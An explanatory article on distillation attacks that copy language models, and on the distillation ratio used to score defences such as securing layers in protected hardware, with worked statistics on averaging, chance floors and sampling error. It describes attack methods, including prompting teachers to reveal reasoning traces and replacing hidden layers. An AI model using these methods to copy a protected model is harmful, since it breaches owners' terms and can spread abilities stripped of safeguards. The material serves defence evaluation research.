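# The distillation ratio and related scores: how resistance to copying is measured for protected language models

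## What is a distillation attack, and what would it mean to resist one?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. The goal was to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one that needed little enough computation to run for many users. In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. A small network of the same size made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own models to offer customers cheaper versions.

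A distillation attack is the same procedure carried out against the wishes of the teacher's owner. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, calls it "adversarial distillation". The attacker typically has only the teacher's outputs, and often breaks the owner's terms of use by training on them. Attackers are drawn to distillation because it is cheaper than independent development. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three rival laboratories of copying the company's Claude models, says it takes a fraction of the time and money. Distillation attacks also raise a safety concern, because a student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

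*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) separates attacks that copy what a model can do from attacks that recover its training data or prompts. Distillation is the first kind. The attacker gets a model that behaves like the teacher but may have entirely different weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### What the student trains on

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. An attacker can therefore train a student on the teacher's text, or on the teacher's probabilities if its owner exposes them.

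A school arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of such problems, shows the difference. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) reproduces it with its worked answer. Julie spends $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red lettuce, and both cost $2 a pound. How many pounds did she buy? In the worked answer, 8 plus 6 is 14, and 14 divided by 2 is 7. An attacker sends the question to the teacher, saves the reply, and trains the student to give the same reply to the same question.

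Training proceeds token by token. Suppose the teacher's reply has reached the total cost and its next token is "14". Suppose also, with invented numbers and only three candidate tokens, that the student currently gives "14" a probability of 0.20, "16" a probability of 0.30 and "48" a probability of 0.50. One training step changes the student's weights so that "14" becomes more probable. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, write such a step as

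$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta)$$

where θ stands for the student's weights, $x_{1:t}$ for the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ for the token the teacher wrote and η for the size of the step. Before the student's network outputs probabilities it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. The step pushes each logit by the gap between the target and the student's present probability. The target is 1 for the token in the teacher's text and 0 for the rest, so the pushes are +0.80 for "14", −0.30 for "16" and −0.50 for "48". If the step acted on the logits directly with η set to 1, the probability of "14" would rise from 0.20 to about 0.46. Real steps are far smaller, and the attacker repeats them over thousands of replies.

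Now suppose the teacher's interface also returns its own probabilities, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With these as the targets, the pushes change to +0.70, −0.22 and −0.48. The student still moves towards "14", but the targets now also indicate that "16" is a likelier mistake than "48". Hinton and colleagues give an example from image recognition. A network shown a picture of a BMW will hardly ever label it a garbage truck, yet it gives that wrong label a far higher probability than "carrot". These ratios between wrong answers reveal how the teacher generalises, and a student that trains on them can often learn from much less data.

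Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities for this reason, which leaves most attackers with only text, but text can still carry a lot of information. If the teacher had replied with only "7", the student would have had one number to imitate and no indication of how to reach it. The worked solution gives the student a target at every intermediate step. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many current models write before they answer. A trace shows the student how to break the problem up as well as the result. Companies usually obscure the full trace, and attackers write prompts to draw it out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some attackers ask the teacher to criticise a piece of reasoning, or to grade one and explain the grade.

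### Querying a service, or taking a model apart

In the more familiar setting, the teacher runs on its owner's computers, and the attacker reaches it through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive replies. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into four stages. The attacker chooses or writes prompts, submits them to the teacher, trains the student on the replies, and evaluates the result. The attacker cannot see the teacher's weights, internal activations or token probabilities. The student normally starts as a capable model that anyone can download. In one of the paper's set-ups, the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth of the teacher's size. The standard allowance was 1,000 queries.

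Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by a query budget (how many calls the attacker may make), a data budget (how many distinct prompts the attacker has) and the features of the interface. They set no limit on the attacker's own computing, because a provider cannot restrict it.

In the other setting, customers cannot send their data to the vendor. A hospital may face rules against uploading patient records, so the vendor has to install the model on the hospital's own machines. The weights then sit on hardware the vendor does not control. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists what a local attacker could read that an API would never expose: code, parameters, memory and the intermediate results of the computation. Processors offer protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that stay isolated even if the operating system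 is compromised, but they have too little memory and are too slow to run a whole large language model.

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a compromise. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. The vendor secures a few layers in protected hardware and leaves the others exposed, so that the customer can still adapt those to its own work.

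The attacker in the experiments knows the design of the secured layers but not their weights. The attacker replaces those layers with new ones of the same design and random weights, then queries the complete model and trains the patched copy to reproduce its outputs. The basic attack set held 51,000 examples. One version of the attack trains every layer of the copy, and another trains only the replacement layers. A third trains the replacements to match the secured layers' outputs, without involving the rest of the model.

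If the vendor secures every layer, the attacker has only the model's outputs, much as with an API. But the student in that experiment has the teacher's architecture and starts with random weights in every layer. An attacker using an API would normally start from a model that can already write English and do arithmetic, so the student in the experiment has far more to learn.

### Ways of defending a model

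Defences fall into a few groups. Hiding layers, as above, forces the attacker to relearn the missing part of the model. Altering outputs means changing the teacher's text so that it is still useful to customers but makes poor training material. For example, antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues) tilts the choice of each token towards those estimated to harm a student. Withholding information means returning less with each reply, such as by leaving out token probabilities or giving a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. Limiting queries includes capping usage, checking who opens an account, and detecting and blocking suspicious traffic. Marking outputs plants a statistical pattern in the text, which the owner can later look for in a suspected copy.

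Providers can combine these approaches. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends both detecting suspicious use and subtly altering the replies that suspected attackers receive.

The families of defence define success differently. A mark is meant to identify the copy afterwards, so it can work perfectly even if the student becomes as good as it would have been without the mark. Liu and colleagues therefore report their detectors' results separately from the student's abilities and do not combine them into a single defence score. The student's test results are the natural measure for hidden layers and altered outputs, which are meant to make the copy worse.

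### Why resistance has to be measured

An answer that is useful to a customer is usually also useful for training a student model. Short of closing the service, the owner can make copying slower, more expensive or less complete, so resistance is a matter of degree. Savani and colleagues set two aims, neither of which makes copying impossible. A student trained on altered text should perform worse than one trained on the teacher's ordinary text, and the altered text should remain probable under the unaltered teacher.

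Huang and colleagues prove that the attack almost surely fails if the secured layer is early enough in the stack, but their proof concerns an idealised network of infinite depth. Llama2-70B, the largest model they tested, has only 80 layers, so they also attacked it and scored the copies. The original solved 53% of the GSM8K test problems. The copy solved about 28% when they secured the original's last two layers, and practically none when they secured its first two. The distillation ratio is the copy's score divided by the original's.

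A score near zero is evidence that one particular attack failed. An attacker with more queries, or a better way of cleaning the replies before training, might do better. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a defence is meaningful only in relation to a stated attacker. Still, running an attack can show that a claim of protection is false, which a description of the defence cannot do.

### What a benchmark score is

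A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Huang and colleagues used sixteen benchmarks, most of which use one of three types of marking rule.

Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, are scored by accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. The software has the model rank the options and takes the top one as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything. Random guessing scores about 25% with four options, which is called the chance level.

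Exact match is stricter. The model writes its own answer, and software compares it with the reference. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores GSM8K this way. The reference for the lettuce problem is 7, which a blind guess will hardly ever match. Simple software can also reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "seven", so part of the score may depend on whether the student has learned the expected format.

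*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, judges a solution only by whether its final answer is correct, so the score can miss damage to the reasoning when a defense alters the teacher's outputs. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports defended teachers whose reasoning degenerated into meaningless tokens and mixed languages while the final answer stayed correct. Such a teacher keeps its full score, even though its reasoning is less useful to a customer who wants to follow it.

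For code the marking rule is whether the program works. HumanEval, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems. The model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and its code counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Two programs can look quite different and both pass. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

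$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n. A model that passes on 34 of 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 17% on that problem, while its pass@10 is about 85%, so a student and a teacher need the same k before anyone compares them. Huang and colleagues use pass@1.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval that adds roughly 764 test cases to each problem and catches many faulty programs that pass the original tests.

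## How is the distillation ratio defined and computed?

On a single test, the distillation ratio is the student's score divided by the teacher's, so a student that scores 20% where the teacher scores 80% has a ratio of 25%. A published figure usually combines ratios from several benchmarks and sometimes several students, and the method of combining them can change the result by more than the difference between two defences.

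The distillation ratio got its present name in stages. It comes from work on partly secured models that began with a workshop paper, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). "Grey-box" means that the attacker can see some of the weights but not others. The workshop paper reported that hiding a single layer of Llama2-7B gave resilience comparable to hiding all 32. The group's next paper, *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), appeared in October 2024. It called the attack a recovery attack and the measure ARR, for average recovery ratio. The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, changed "recovery" to "distillation" and ARR to ADR. The group also renamed its defence from SCARA to SOLID, but one table in the final appendix still uses the old name.

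The older word describes the experiment better, since the attacker replaces the hidden layers of a model whose other layers are visible. Readers may well take "distillation ratio" to refer to a student model trained through an API.

### What each expectation averages over

For a set of secured layers I, the definition is

$$R(I) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(\text{student}_I,\, Y)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,s(\text{teacher},\, Y)\,]}$$

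Here student$_I$ is the copy the attacker builds when the layers in I are hidden, Y stands for the reference answers, and s is the benchmark's scoring rule, such as accuracy or pass@1. 𝔼 is the expected value, meaning the average over unlimited repetitions.

The teacher's weights are fixed, so the expectation in the denominator is over test questions. The teacher would score slightly differently on another sample of equally hard questions.

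The numerator also averages over test questions, but it depends on randomness in training as well. The attacker's replacement layers start from random weights, and training goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs of the same attack produce different students. The expected score therefore describes the attack procedure rather than any one student. A tester estimates it by training several students from different seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and averaging their scores.

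The tester can average the students' scores and then divide, or divide each score and then average. Both orders give the same result on a single benchmark, because every student has the same denominator, but they can give different results across several benchmarks, where the denominators differ.

### The fully secured baseline

If the model has L layers, [L] denotes all of them, and R([L]) is the ratio for a fully secured model, whose student starts with random weights throughout. Over K benchmarks, the average distillation ratio and its excess over this baseline are

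$$\text{ADR}(I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(I), \qquad \Delta\text{ADR}(I) = \text{ADR}(I) - \text{ADR}([L])$$

The excess measures how much the exposed layers helped the attacker. Suppose a vendor hides one of 32 layers and the student reaches an ADR of 25%. That figure alone does not show whether the 31 exposed layers helped. If the ADR is also 25% when the vendor hides every layer, the exposed layers did not help this attacker.

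Huang and colleagues turn the comparison into a design rule. The vendor looks for the smallest secured set that satisfies

$$R(I) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, R([L])$$

where ε is the tolerance. With a baseline of 22.8% and ε = 0.05, a set qualifies if its ratio is at most 23.9%. With ε = 1 the limit doubles to 45.6%. To avoid running an attack on every candidate set, they choose the set with a cheaper estimate called distillation difficulty. They varied ε from 0.05 to 1 and found that the ΔADR of the chosen sets changed little.

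In principle, ΔADR should never be negative. An attacker who has 31 of the teacher's layers can always discard them and start from random weights, so the best attack on a partly secured model is at least as good as the best attack on a fully secured one. The published results do include some negative values, which must come from random error or from attacks that use the available layers poorly.

### The experiments behind the published averages

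The main experiments used five teachers: Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), and the chat versions of Llama2-70B and Llama2-7B. A sixth teacher, OPT-350M, was used to test the method's limits on a small model.

The paper tests three attacks: FT-all trains every layer of the copy, FT-closed (called FT-secure in the appendix) trains only the replacement layers, and SEM matches the secured layers' outputs. The basic attack set has 51,000 examples, half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, and half from the auxiliary training questions that accompany MMLU.

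For the smaller teachers, Huang and colleagues ran FT-all and FT-closed for five passes over this set in batches of 128, or about 2,000 weight updates, and repeated each run with three seeds. For Llama2-70B, they made three passes, or about 1,200 updates, with a single seed. They report that the training loss had stabilised by then.

They then scored each student on sixteen benchmarks in six groups: commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, world knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability. The number of solved examples in the prompt ranged from none for most multiple-choice tests to eight for GSM8K. A ratio is meaningful only if the student and teacher get the same prompts, because extra examples can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

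The table gives the ADRs under FT-all for the four teachers in the paper's main comparison. "First layers" means the first two layers for Llama2-70B and Phi-2, and the first layer for the two 7B models. The column for all but the first six layers is for SAP-DP, a rival scheme that also adds noise to the model's logits. The last column is for DarkneTZ, which follows earlier work on small models in protecting only the output end.

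| Teacher | First layers secured | All but first six secured | All layers secured | Last layer secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

For Llama2-70B, ΔADR is −0.9 points with the first two layers secured and +55.1 points with only the last. The other two attacks on the same teacher had nearly the same results, with distillation ratios of 22.6% and 22.4% for the first two layers and 78.1% and 77.4% for the last.

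The position of the hidden layers matters far more than their number. Hiding two layers at the bottom of an 80-layer model limited this attacker to about the same score as hiding all 80, while hiding one layer at the top gave little protection. Guessing alone earns points on many of the benchmarks, so the figures near 22% do not mean that the attacker copied a fifth of the model.

### Rebuilding an average from the raw scores

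The appendix lists the teachers' and students' scores, so anyone can repeat the division. The scores for Llama2-70B with its first two layers secured are as follows.

| Benchmark | Task | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | everyday physics | 80.69 | 50.49 | 62.6% |
| Winogrande | working out what a word refers to | 74.74 | 51.22 | 68.5% |
| ARC-easy | school science | 80.35 | 25.63 | 31.9% |
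| ARC-challenge | harder school science | 53.24 | 20.48 | 38.5% |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 82.15 | 25.77 | 31.4% |
| LAMBADA | predicting a passage's last word | 75.07 | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions on a passage | 86.70 | 37.92 | 43.7% |
| SQuADv2, exact match | finding an answer in a passage | 51.23 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| SQuADv2, F1 | the same, with credit for overlap | 67.43 | 1.01 | 1.5% |
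| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 44.80 | 24.40 | 54.5% |
| NaturalQuestions | factual questions | 32.38 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 73.47 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| MBPP | short programs | 24.80 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| HumanEval | short programs | 25.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 53.15 | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 63.09 | 23.22 | 36.8% |
| BBH | mixed hard tasks | 61.40 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

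The seventeen ratios add up to 369.4%, so their mean is 21.73%. The appendix gives the same mean, but the main results table gives 21.9%.

The difference comes from BoolQ. The main table gives the BoolQ ratio as 47.2%, which is 37.92 divided by 80.35. But 80.35 is the teacher's score on ARC-easy, and its BoolQ score was 86.70. Dividing by each teacher's ARC-easy score also reproduces the BoolQ entries for the first-layers students of the other three teachers. This substitution shifts these ADRs by at most 0.3 points, so it changes no conclusion, but readers need to know about it to reproduce the headline figure.

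The appendix doesn't give the raw scores behind the 77.9% for Llama2-70B with its last layer secured. It gives them for the same model with the last two layers secured, and those average about 75%, so the published figure is plausible.

There are seventeen rows for sixteen benchmarks because SQuADv2 is scored twice, once by exact match and once by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. SQuADv2 therefore has twice the weight of any other benchmark. If its two ratios are averaged first, the ADR rises from 21.7% to 23.0%.

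Weighting the six groups of abilities equally changes the result more. Commonsense reasoning has five rows and mathematics has one, so the plain average gives more weight to multiple-choice reasoning tests, where this student scored best. Averaging within each group and then across the six groups gives 14.2%. None of these weightings is the correct one. A vendor who mainly fears the loss of coding ability has little reason to give code only two rows out of seventeen. But the results of two papers can be compared only if both use the same weights.

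### A mean of ratios or a ratio of means

The appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper uses the name "average distillation ratio" for two different calculations. The clearest case is Llama2-7B with its first layer secured. Two tables give its ADR as 25.03% and 25.07%, and a third gives 30.76%. The second and third of these figures come from identical raw scores. (The 25.03% reflects a slightly different SQuADv2 score.)

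The lower figures are means of ratios. As in the definition of ADR, each is the average, across benchmarks, of the student's score divided by the teacher's. The higher figure is a ratio of means, the average of the student's seventeen scores (15.82) divided by the average of the teacher's (51.44).

Writing $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the student's and teacher's scores on benchmark k, the second calculation is

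$$\frac{\sum_k A_k}{\sum_k B_k} = \sum_k \frac{B_k}{\sum_j B_j}\, R_k$$

so the ratio of means is also an average of the ratios, but one that weights each benchmark by the teacher's score on it. Llama2-7B scored 76.66 on PIQA and 10.90 on HumanEval. In the mean of ratios both have a weight of 5.9%. In the ratio of means, PIQA has 8.8% and HumanEval 1.2%.

The gap between the two has a simple form:

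$$\text{ratio of means} - \text{mean of ratios} = \frac{\text{Cov}(B_k, R_k)}{\bar{B}}$$

where the covariance runs over benchmarks and $\bar{B}$ is the teacher's average score. The ratio of means is higher whenever the student does relatively well on the benchmarks where the teacher scores high. That was the case here. Llama2-7B scored well on multiple-choice tests, where even a student that guesses collects points, and poorly on programming and arithmetic, where the student got nothing.

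When the student does well on every task, the two calculations nearly agree. With only the thirty-first of Llama2-7B's 32 layers secured, the ratio of means is 86.2% and the mean of ratios is 85.4%. The choice therefore matters most for strong defences. In the main comparison, their ADRs differ by at most two points for each teacher.

The choice between averaging the ratios and dividing the averages can also reverse a ranking. In an invented example, the teacher scores 80 and 20 on two benchmarks. The student scores 40 and 0 under the first defence, and 20 and 10 under the second. The mean of the ratios is 25% for the first defence and 37.5% for the second, so the first looks safer. Dividing the student's mean score by the teacher's gives 40% and 30%, which makes the second look safer.

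The mean of ratios prevents an easy test with high scores from outweighing a hard one, but it magnifies small changes on tests where the teacher scores poorly. For example, Llama2-7B solved only about 18 of HumanEval's 164 problems. If the student solves one more problem, the HumanEval ratio rises by 5.6 points and the whole ADR by 0.3 points. The same problem adds less than 0.1 points to the ratio of means.

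Either calculation can rank defences consistently within one table. But a score of 25% in one table and 31% in another doesn't show that a defence got weaker, because the tables may use different calculations.

### The sampling error of a ratio

Every score in these tables comes from a limited number of questions. The tables have no error bars, but the approximate error of a ratio is easy to derive.

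Let A be the student's true score and B the teacher's, with R = A/B. A particular test gives A + a and B + b, where a and b are small accidents of which questions it contains. If b is small compared with B, then

$$\hat{R} = \frac{A+a}{B+b} \approx R\left(1 + \frac{a}{A} - \frac{b}{B}\right)$$

The relative error of the ratio is thus the student's relative error minus the teacher's. Squaring the deviation from R and taking the average gives

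$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx R^2\left[\frac{\text{Var}(A)}{A^2} + \frac{\text{Var}(B)}{B^2} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{AB}\right]$$

where Var(A), Var(B) and Cov(A,B) refer to the measured scores. For a test of n questions marked right or wrong, Var(A) is A(1 − A)/n, and likewise for B.

OpenBookQA has 500 test questions. Llama2-70B got 224 of them right, or 44.8%, and the student from the version with two secured layers got 122, or 24.4%. The ratio is 54.5%. The student's term in the brackets is 0.0062 and the teacher's is 0.0025. If the covariance is zero, the standard error of the ratio is

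$$0.545 \times \sqrt{0.0062 + 0.0025} \approx 0.051$$

or 5.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 45% to 64%. Most of the error comes from the student, because a given number of questions is a larger fraction of a low score.

The student of the fully secured Llama2-70B got 128 questions right, for a ratio of 57.1%. The two defences differ by six questions, or 2.7 points, on this benchmark. If the two students' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the result gives no reason to prefer one defence to the other.

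Averaging over benchmarks reduces the error. If all seventeen rows had independent errors of 5.1 points, the standard error of the ADR would be 5.1/√17, or about 1.2 points. The error from sampling questions should be smaller than that, because several of the benchmarks have thousands of questions.

The formula fails when the student gets nothing right. With A = 0, the estimated variance of the student's score is also zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the student can never succeed. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in n attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, or 1.8% for HumanEval. Llama2-70B scored 25% there, so the student's true ratio could be as high as about 0.07 even though its measured ratio is "0.00".

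### Using the same questions for both models

The covariance term is useful because the teacher and student answer the same test questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and part of the sampling error cancels in the ratio.

An invented example shows how much. On a 500-question test, the teacher scores 80% and the student 60%, so the ratio is 75%. Their answers overlap as follows.

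| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 280 | 20 |
| Student wrong | 120 | 80 |

If the two models' successes were unrelated, both would be right on 48% of the questions. Here both are right on 56%, so the covariance of the two scores is (0.56 − 0.48)/500, or 0.00016. The standard error of the ratio is 3.2 points without the covariance term and 2.6 points with it. Getting the same reduction by adding questions would take a test of nearly 800 questions.

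The calculation requires a record of which questions each model got right. Huang and colleagues publish only total scores, so a reader can compute the wider interval but not the narrower one. This probably matters little for the students near 22%, because a guessing student's answers have little to do with which questions the teacher gets wrong. It matters more for successful copies, such as those made from the models with only the last layer secured.

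Pairing also applies when comparing two defences. The difference between their ratios on one benchmark is $(A_1 - A_2)/B$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two students' scores and $B$ is the teacher's. When the students' scores are close, error in $B$ hardly matters because it only rescales a small difference. The uncertainty in the difference then depends mainly on how often one student was right and the other wrong on the same question.

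A tester can use the bootstrap instead of a formula. The tester draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the ratio and repeats the process several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting ratios estimates the standard error. Using the same questions for both models in each draw accounts for the pairing.

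### Training seeds

More test questions cannot remove the other source of chance, the training run. Suppose that an attacker trains three students with different seeds, and that on the invented test above they score 58%, 60% and 62%. The standard deviation is 2 points, so the standard error of their average is 2 divided by the square root of 3, or about 1.2 points. Dividing by the teacher's 80% turns this into 1.4 points of ratio. Combined with the paired error of 2.6 points, the total is about 2.9 points. (Errors from separate sources add as squares.)

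Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. With so few, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from the usual 1.96 to 4.3, so seed variation alone would leave an uncertainty of about 5 points either way in the students' average score. Huang and colleagues used one seed for Llama2-70B, the largest teacher in the study and the source of its most prominent figures, which makes it impossible to estimate the spread for that teacher. For the other teachers, they report the average over three seeds without the individual results.

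The random seed can greatly change the score of a student that has learned almost nothing. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so a student that always answers "yes" scores 62.2%, and one that always answers "no" scores 37.8%. In the appendix, students of Llama2-70B, Mistral-7B and OPT-350M score exactly 37.83, which suggests that they answered "no" to every question. If another seed had made such a student of Llama2-70B always answer "yes", its BoolQ ratio would have risen from 44% to 72% and its ADR by 1.7 points, though it would have understood the passages no better. That rise in ADR is larger than the 0.9-point gap between securing two layers and securing all 80.

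Averaging across benchmarks reduces errors from seeds less than errors from questions, because the same student is scored on all sixteen benchmarks and an unlucky training run can lower many of its scores together. It is safer to compute a separate ADR for each seed and look at the spread of those averages. To compare two defences, the tester would do this for both and check whether the ranges overlap.

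By these standards, the 55-point gap between securing all of Llama2-70B and securing only its last layer is far too large to be sampling error, and gaps of 51 to 67 points for the other three teachers support this. The order of the three stronger arrangements is less certain. Their ADRs for Llama2-70B range from 21.8% to 22.8%, and the order could change if one student switched its usual answer on BoolQ.

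## What do ratios of 0%, 22% and 100% mean?

A program that picked its answers at random would have an average distillation ratio (ADR) of about 23% against Llama2-70B. The student of the fully secured Llama2-70B started from random weights and scored 22.5%. An attacker who copies nothing therefore still gets an ADR of about 22%, rather than 0%.

### The chance floor

Each PIQA question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The fully secured student scored 50.82%. With about 1,800 questions in the test, luck could easily account for the extra 0.82 points. Yet dividing the student's score by the teacher's 80.69% gives a ratio of 63%. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the student scored 23.01%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and its ratio is still 36%.

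Calculating the ADR of a pure guesser takes only the teacher's scores, which Huang and colleagues list in their appendix. Eight of the seventeen rows are tests on which guessing earns points. (A few ARC questions have three or five options, but 25% is close enough.)

| Benchmark | Chance | Teacher | Student | Guesser's ratio | Student's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 80.69 | 50.82 | 62.0% | 63.0% |
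| Winogrande | 50 | 74.74 | 51.07 | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| ARC-easy | 25 | 80.35 | 25.17 | 31.1% | 31.3% |
| ARC-challenge | 25 | 53.24 | 23.55 | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 82.15 | 26.65 | 30.4% | 32.4% |
| BoolQ | 50 | 86.70 | 43.30 | 57.7% | 49.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 44.80 | 25.60 | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.09 | 23.01 | 39.6% | 36.5% |

On the other nine rows the model has to write its own answer, so a guesser scores zero. The guesser's eight ratios add up to 390.5%, so its average over all seventeen rows is 23.0%. The student's ratios add up to 383.3%, almost all of it from the same eight rows. The student falls behind the guesser only because of BoolQ, where it answered "no" too often.

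The 22% combines eight multiple-choice ratios that average about 49% with nine written-answer ratios that are zero or close to it. The same guesser would score 49% on the multiple-choice tests alone and 0% on the written-answer tests alone, even though the attacker would have learned equally little in each case.

Some of these students probably chose the same letter for every question instead of guessing at random. The fully secured students of Phi-2 and Phi-1.5 both score exactly 22.95 on MMLU, averaged over three seeds, and two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place by chance.

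### Subtracting chance

The obvious repair is to measure both models from the chance level c. With A for the student's score and B for the teacher's, the chance-corrected ratio is

$$R_c = \frac{A - c}{B - c}$$

On PIQA, the fully secured student's corrected ratio is 0.82/30.69, or 2.7%. On MMLU, it is −1.99/38.09, or −5.2%. Both are close to zero, even though the raw ratios of 63% and 36% are very different.

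The same correction is in use for single models. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options. It gives each answer a chance-adjusted score of

$$\frac{a_i - c_i}{1 - c_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is one divided by the number of options. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong one costs a third of a point with four options and a full point with two, so that random guessing averages zero. If every question has the same number of options, the average over the test is (A − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the student's average by the teacher's cancels the 1 − c and leaves the corrected ratio above.

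Rearranging the formula shows how the raw ratio R depends on the corrected one:

$$R = \frac{c}{B} + \left(1 - \frac{c}{B}\right) R_c$$

The first term is the ratio of a student that guesses at random. For PIQA it is 62%, so the raw ratio runs from 62% for a student that has learned nothing to 100% for one that matches the teacher. A student with half the teacher's margin over chance would have a raw ratio of 81%.

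Applying the correction to all seventeen rows, with c = 0 for the written-answer tests, gives these averages for Llama2-70B:

| Layers secured | Raw ADR | Chance-corrected ADR |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 22.5% | −0.9% |
| First two | 21.7% | −2.7% |
| Last two | 75.3% | 74.0% |

The correction lowers the strong defences' scores by more than 20 points and the weak one's by about one point. The paper's main finding still holds and is arguably clearer. This attack recovered nothing measurable when the first two layers were protected, but it recovered about three quarters of the teacher's margin when only the last two were protected.

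Replacing negative ratios with zero would push the average up, because a guessing student's scores scatter on both sides of chance. The −2.7% in the table comes mostly from BoolQ and ARC-challenge. On BoolQ the student apparently always answered "no", which scores lower than a coin toss. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher, so it's debatable which of the three scores is the right floor. A tester could settle this by scoring a few untrained models with the same software and using their average as c.

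The correction also makes the ratio less precise. On OpenBookQA, the teacher scores only 19.8 points above chance. With 500 questions, the standard error of a guessing student's score is about 1.9 points, which becomes nearly 10 percentage points in the corrected ratio when divided by the teacher's margin. A corrected ratio of 10% on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the student learned anything.

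GSM8K and HumanEval scores need no correction, but a student can have a ratio of 0% on either even after recovering much of the teacher's ability, because it must get a whole chain of steps right to score at all. When Huang and colleagues secured only the twenty-third of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the student had about 60% of the teacher's margin over chance on PIQA and HellaSwag, but it solved no HumanEval problems and almost none from GSM8K.

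### Ratios above 100%

A ratio can exceed 100%, because the definition allows a student to outscore its teacher. With only the last layer of Llama2-7B secured, the student's ratio was 110% on MMLU and 101% on BBH. The teacher scored 45.83% on MMLU, so the student must have scored about 50%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gap of more than four points is far too large to be sampling error.

The attack set is a likely explanation. Half of it consists of MMLU training questions. These are separate from the test questions, but they train the student on thousands of exam-style multiple-choice questions, and the teacher, a general chat model, may have had much less of this training. It would teach the student the format of the answers and perhaps some of the content. If the training answers came from the public dataset rather than from the teacher, the student would also have learned the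 correct answers to some questions that the teacher gets wrong.

Results for other secured layers fit this explanation. With the nineteenth layer secured, the student scored 48.20% on MMLU, 105% of the teacher's score. The same student got 0% on GSM8K and both programming tests, and under 2% on TriviaQA, where the teacher got 57%. With the seventeenth layer secured, the student had 94% of the teacher's MMLU score and less than 1% on BBH. These students are unlikely to have recovered nearly all of the teacher's academic knowledge but almost none of its trivia.

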